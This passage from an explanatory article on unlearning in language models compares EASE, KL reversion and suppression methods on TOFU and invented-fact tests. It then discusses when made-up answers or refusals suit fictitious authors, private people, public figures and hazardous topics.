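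Their method, EASE, published in November 2026, approximates Δ with two small assistant models:

1. Find the retained questions most similar to the forget-set questions.
2. Train a deletion assistant to predict the answers to both groups, and to make nearly uniform predictions on the other retained data.
3. Train a compensation assistant on the similar retained questions only, with nearly uniform predictions on everything else.
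4. Whenever the main model chooses a token, subtract the deletion assistant's scores from its own and add the compensation assistant's, each multiplied by a weight, often 0.8.

Whatever the two assistants share roughly cancels out, so the correction should affect the forgotten facts but not similar facts about other people.

Cong and colleagues measured how far each method's distribution of truth ratios was from the retain-only model's, using Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% split. The divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.268 for SimNPO, and 0.050 for ULD, an earlier method that uses only a deletion assistant. The uncertainty ranges for EASE and ULD overlap.

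Another test used 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten and one retained author. A smaller Llama model's word overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.37 to 0.25, slightly below the retain-only model's 0.28. Its overlap with the retained answers stayed at about 0.26.

EASE is sensitive to its settings. The main 5% experiment used 40 similar retained questions, and changing only this number to 20 or 80 reduced word overlap on the retain set from 79% to less than 4%. EASE is also a weak response to a request for erasure. It leaves the original weights unchanged and corrects the output during generation. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as external filters, because anyone with the original weights could still retrieve the facts.

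Matching the retain-only model more closely answers the objection about assigned targets but not the one about misinformation, because EASE still makes false statements. When asked for the author born in Taipei, EASE answered "Chien-Ming Lin", one letter away from the name the retain-only model invented. When asked which award Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had received and for which book, the retain-only model vaguely mentioned several French-language awards, while EASE changed his name to "Basil Mahfruz" and invented both a prize and a book.

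Cong and colleagues did not compare EASE with AltPO. Their DPO baseline trains the model to prefer "I don't know", so the results don't show whether EASE works better than training on alternative answers.

### Restoring the earlier predictions

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung compared suppression with methods that restore the predictions a model made before it learned the unwanted facts. One of these methods, KL reversion, trains the model to match its earlier predictions on the forget set and its current predictions on the retain set. Another subtracts from the model's weights the change that training on the forget set alone would cause.

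Nine small models were each taught four invented facts to forget and four to keep. Repeating this with five random seeds gave 45 cases. Each case had a reference model, trained the same way but without the facts to forget. A separate test used TOFU with Phi-1.5. The table shows the divergence from the reference model, where lower is better.

| Test | Restoration | Gradient ascent and NPO |
|---|---|---|
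| Invented facts | About 2–4 | About 5–7 |
| TOFU | About 0.1 | 0.7–1.2 |

Restoration looks clearly better here, but these figures come from questions worded as they were in training. Yang and Yeung also tested the invented facts with new wordings. Models that were adequate by the first measure still favoured the forgotten facts by an average of 2.82 nats more than a model that had never learned them. Repeated retraining usually shifted such scores by less than one nat, so the gap is far larger than chance variation. None of the models trained with KL reversion passed the strictest test, because they still retained the facts when the wording changed.

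Yang and Yeung did not test alternative answers either, although KL reversion is closely related. If a developer sampled answers from the earlier model, without showing it the true answer, and trained the new model on them with ordinary NLL, the loss would be lowest when the new model matched the earlier one. AltPO differs in that it includes the true answer in the prompt, uses only a few samples and penalises the old answer. Comparing KL reversion with AltPO on reworded questions would show whether the earlier model's full set of predictions is a better target than five made-up answers.

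However, the earlier model is still an assigned target. It was not trained on the retain set, so its made-up answer about Hsiao may differ from that of a model trained on 180 other authors.

### Different subjects call for different answers

Made-up answers are a sensible aim for questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. A false answer about them can't harm a real person, and researchers can compare the model's guesses with those of a model trained only on the retain data.

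The privacy argument for a plausible guess is strongest for private individuals, because few outsiders would notice anything odd. But few would notice that the guess was false either, and the person may never learn about it. If the model can reliably decline questions about all unknown people, declining protects privacy without spreading misinformation. Otherwise, the developer has to choose between a refusal that may reveal the deletion and a falsehood that may harm the person.

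Public figures appear in so many documents that if a few were removed, a model trained only on the rest could still answer most questions about them. A request to forget everything about such a person is closer to what Yoon and colleagues call a policy, since somebody has to decide whether it covers the person's books, quotations and film adaptations. An invented answer would be easy to expose and could mislead many users, so it is better for the model to refuse openly.

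With hazardous topics, the aim is usually to remove an ability, and there may be no definite forget set to exclude when defining a retain-only model. A refusal reveals little, because users already expect models to decline dangerous requests. False answers might frustrate an attacker, but they could also hurt people with legitimate questions. Gu, Du and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. After unlearning with RMU, a model made up a description of the drug that could endanger a patient who believed it.
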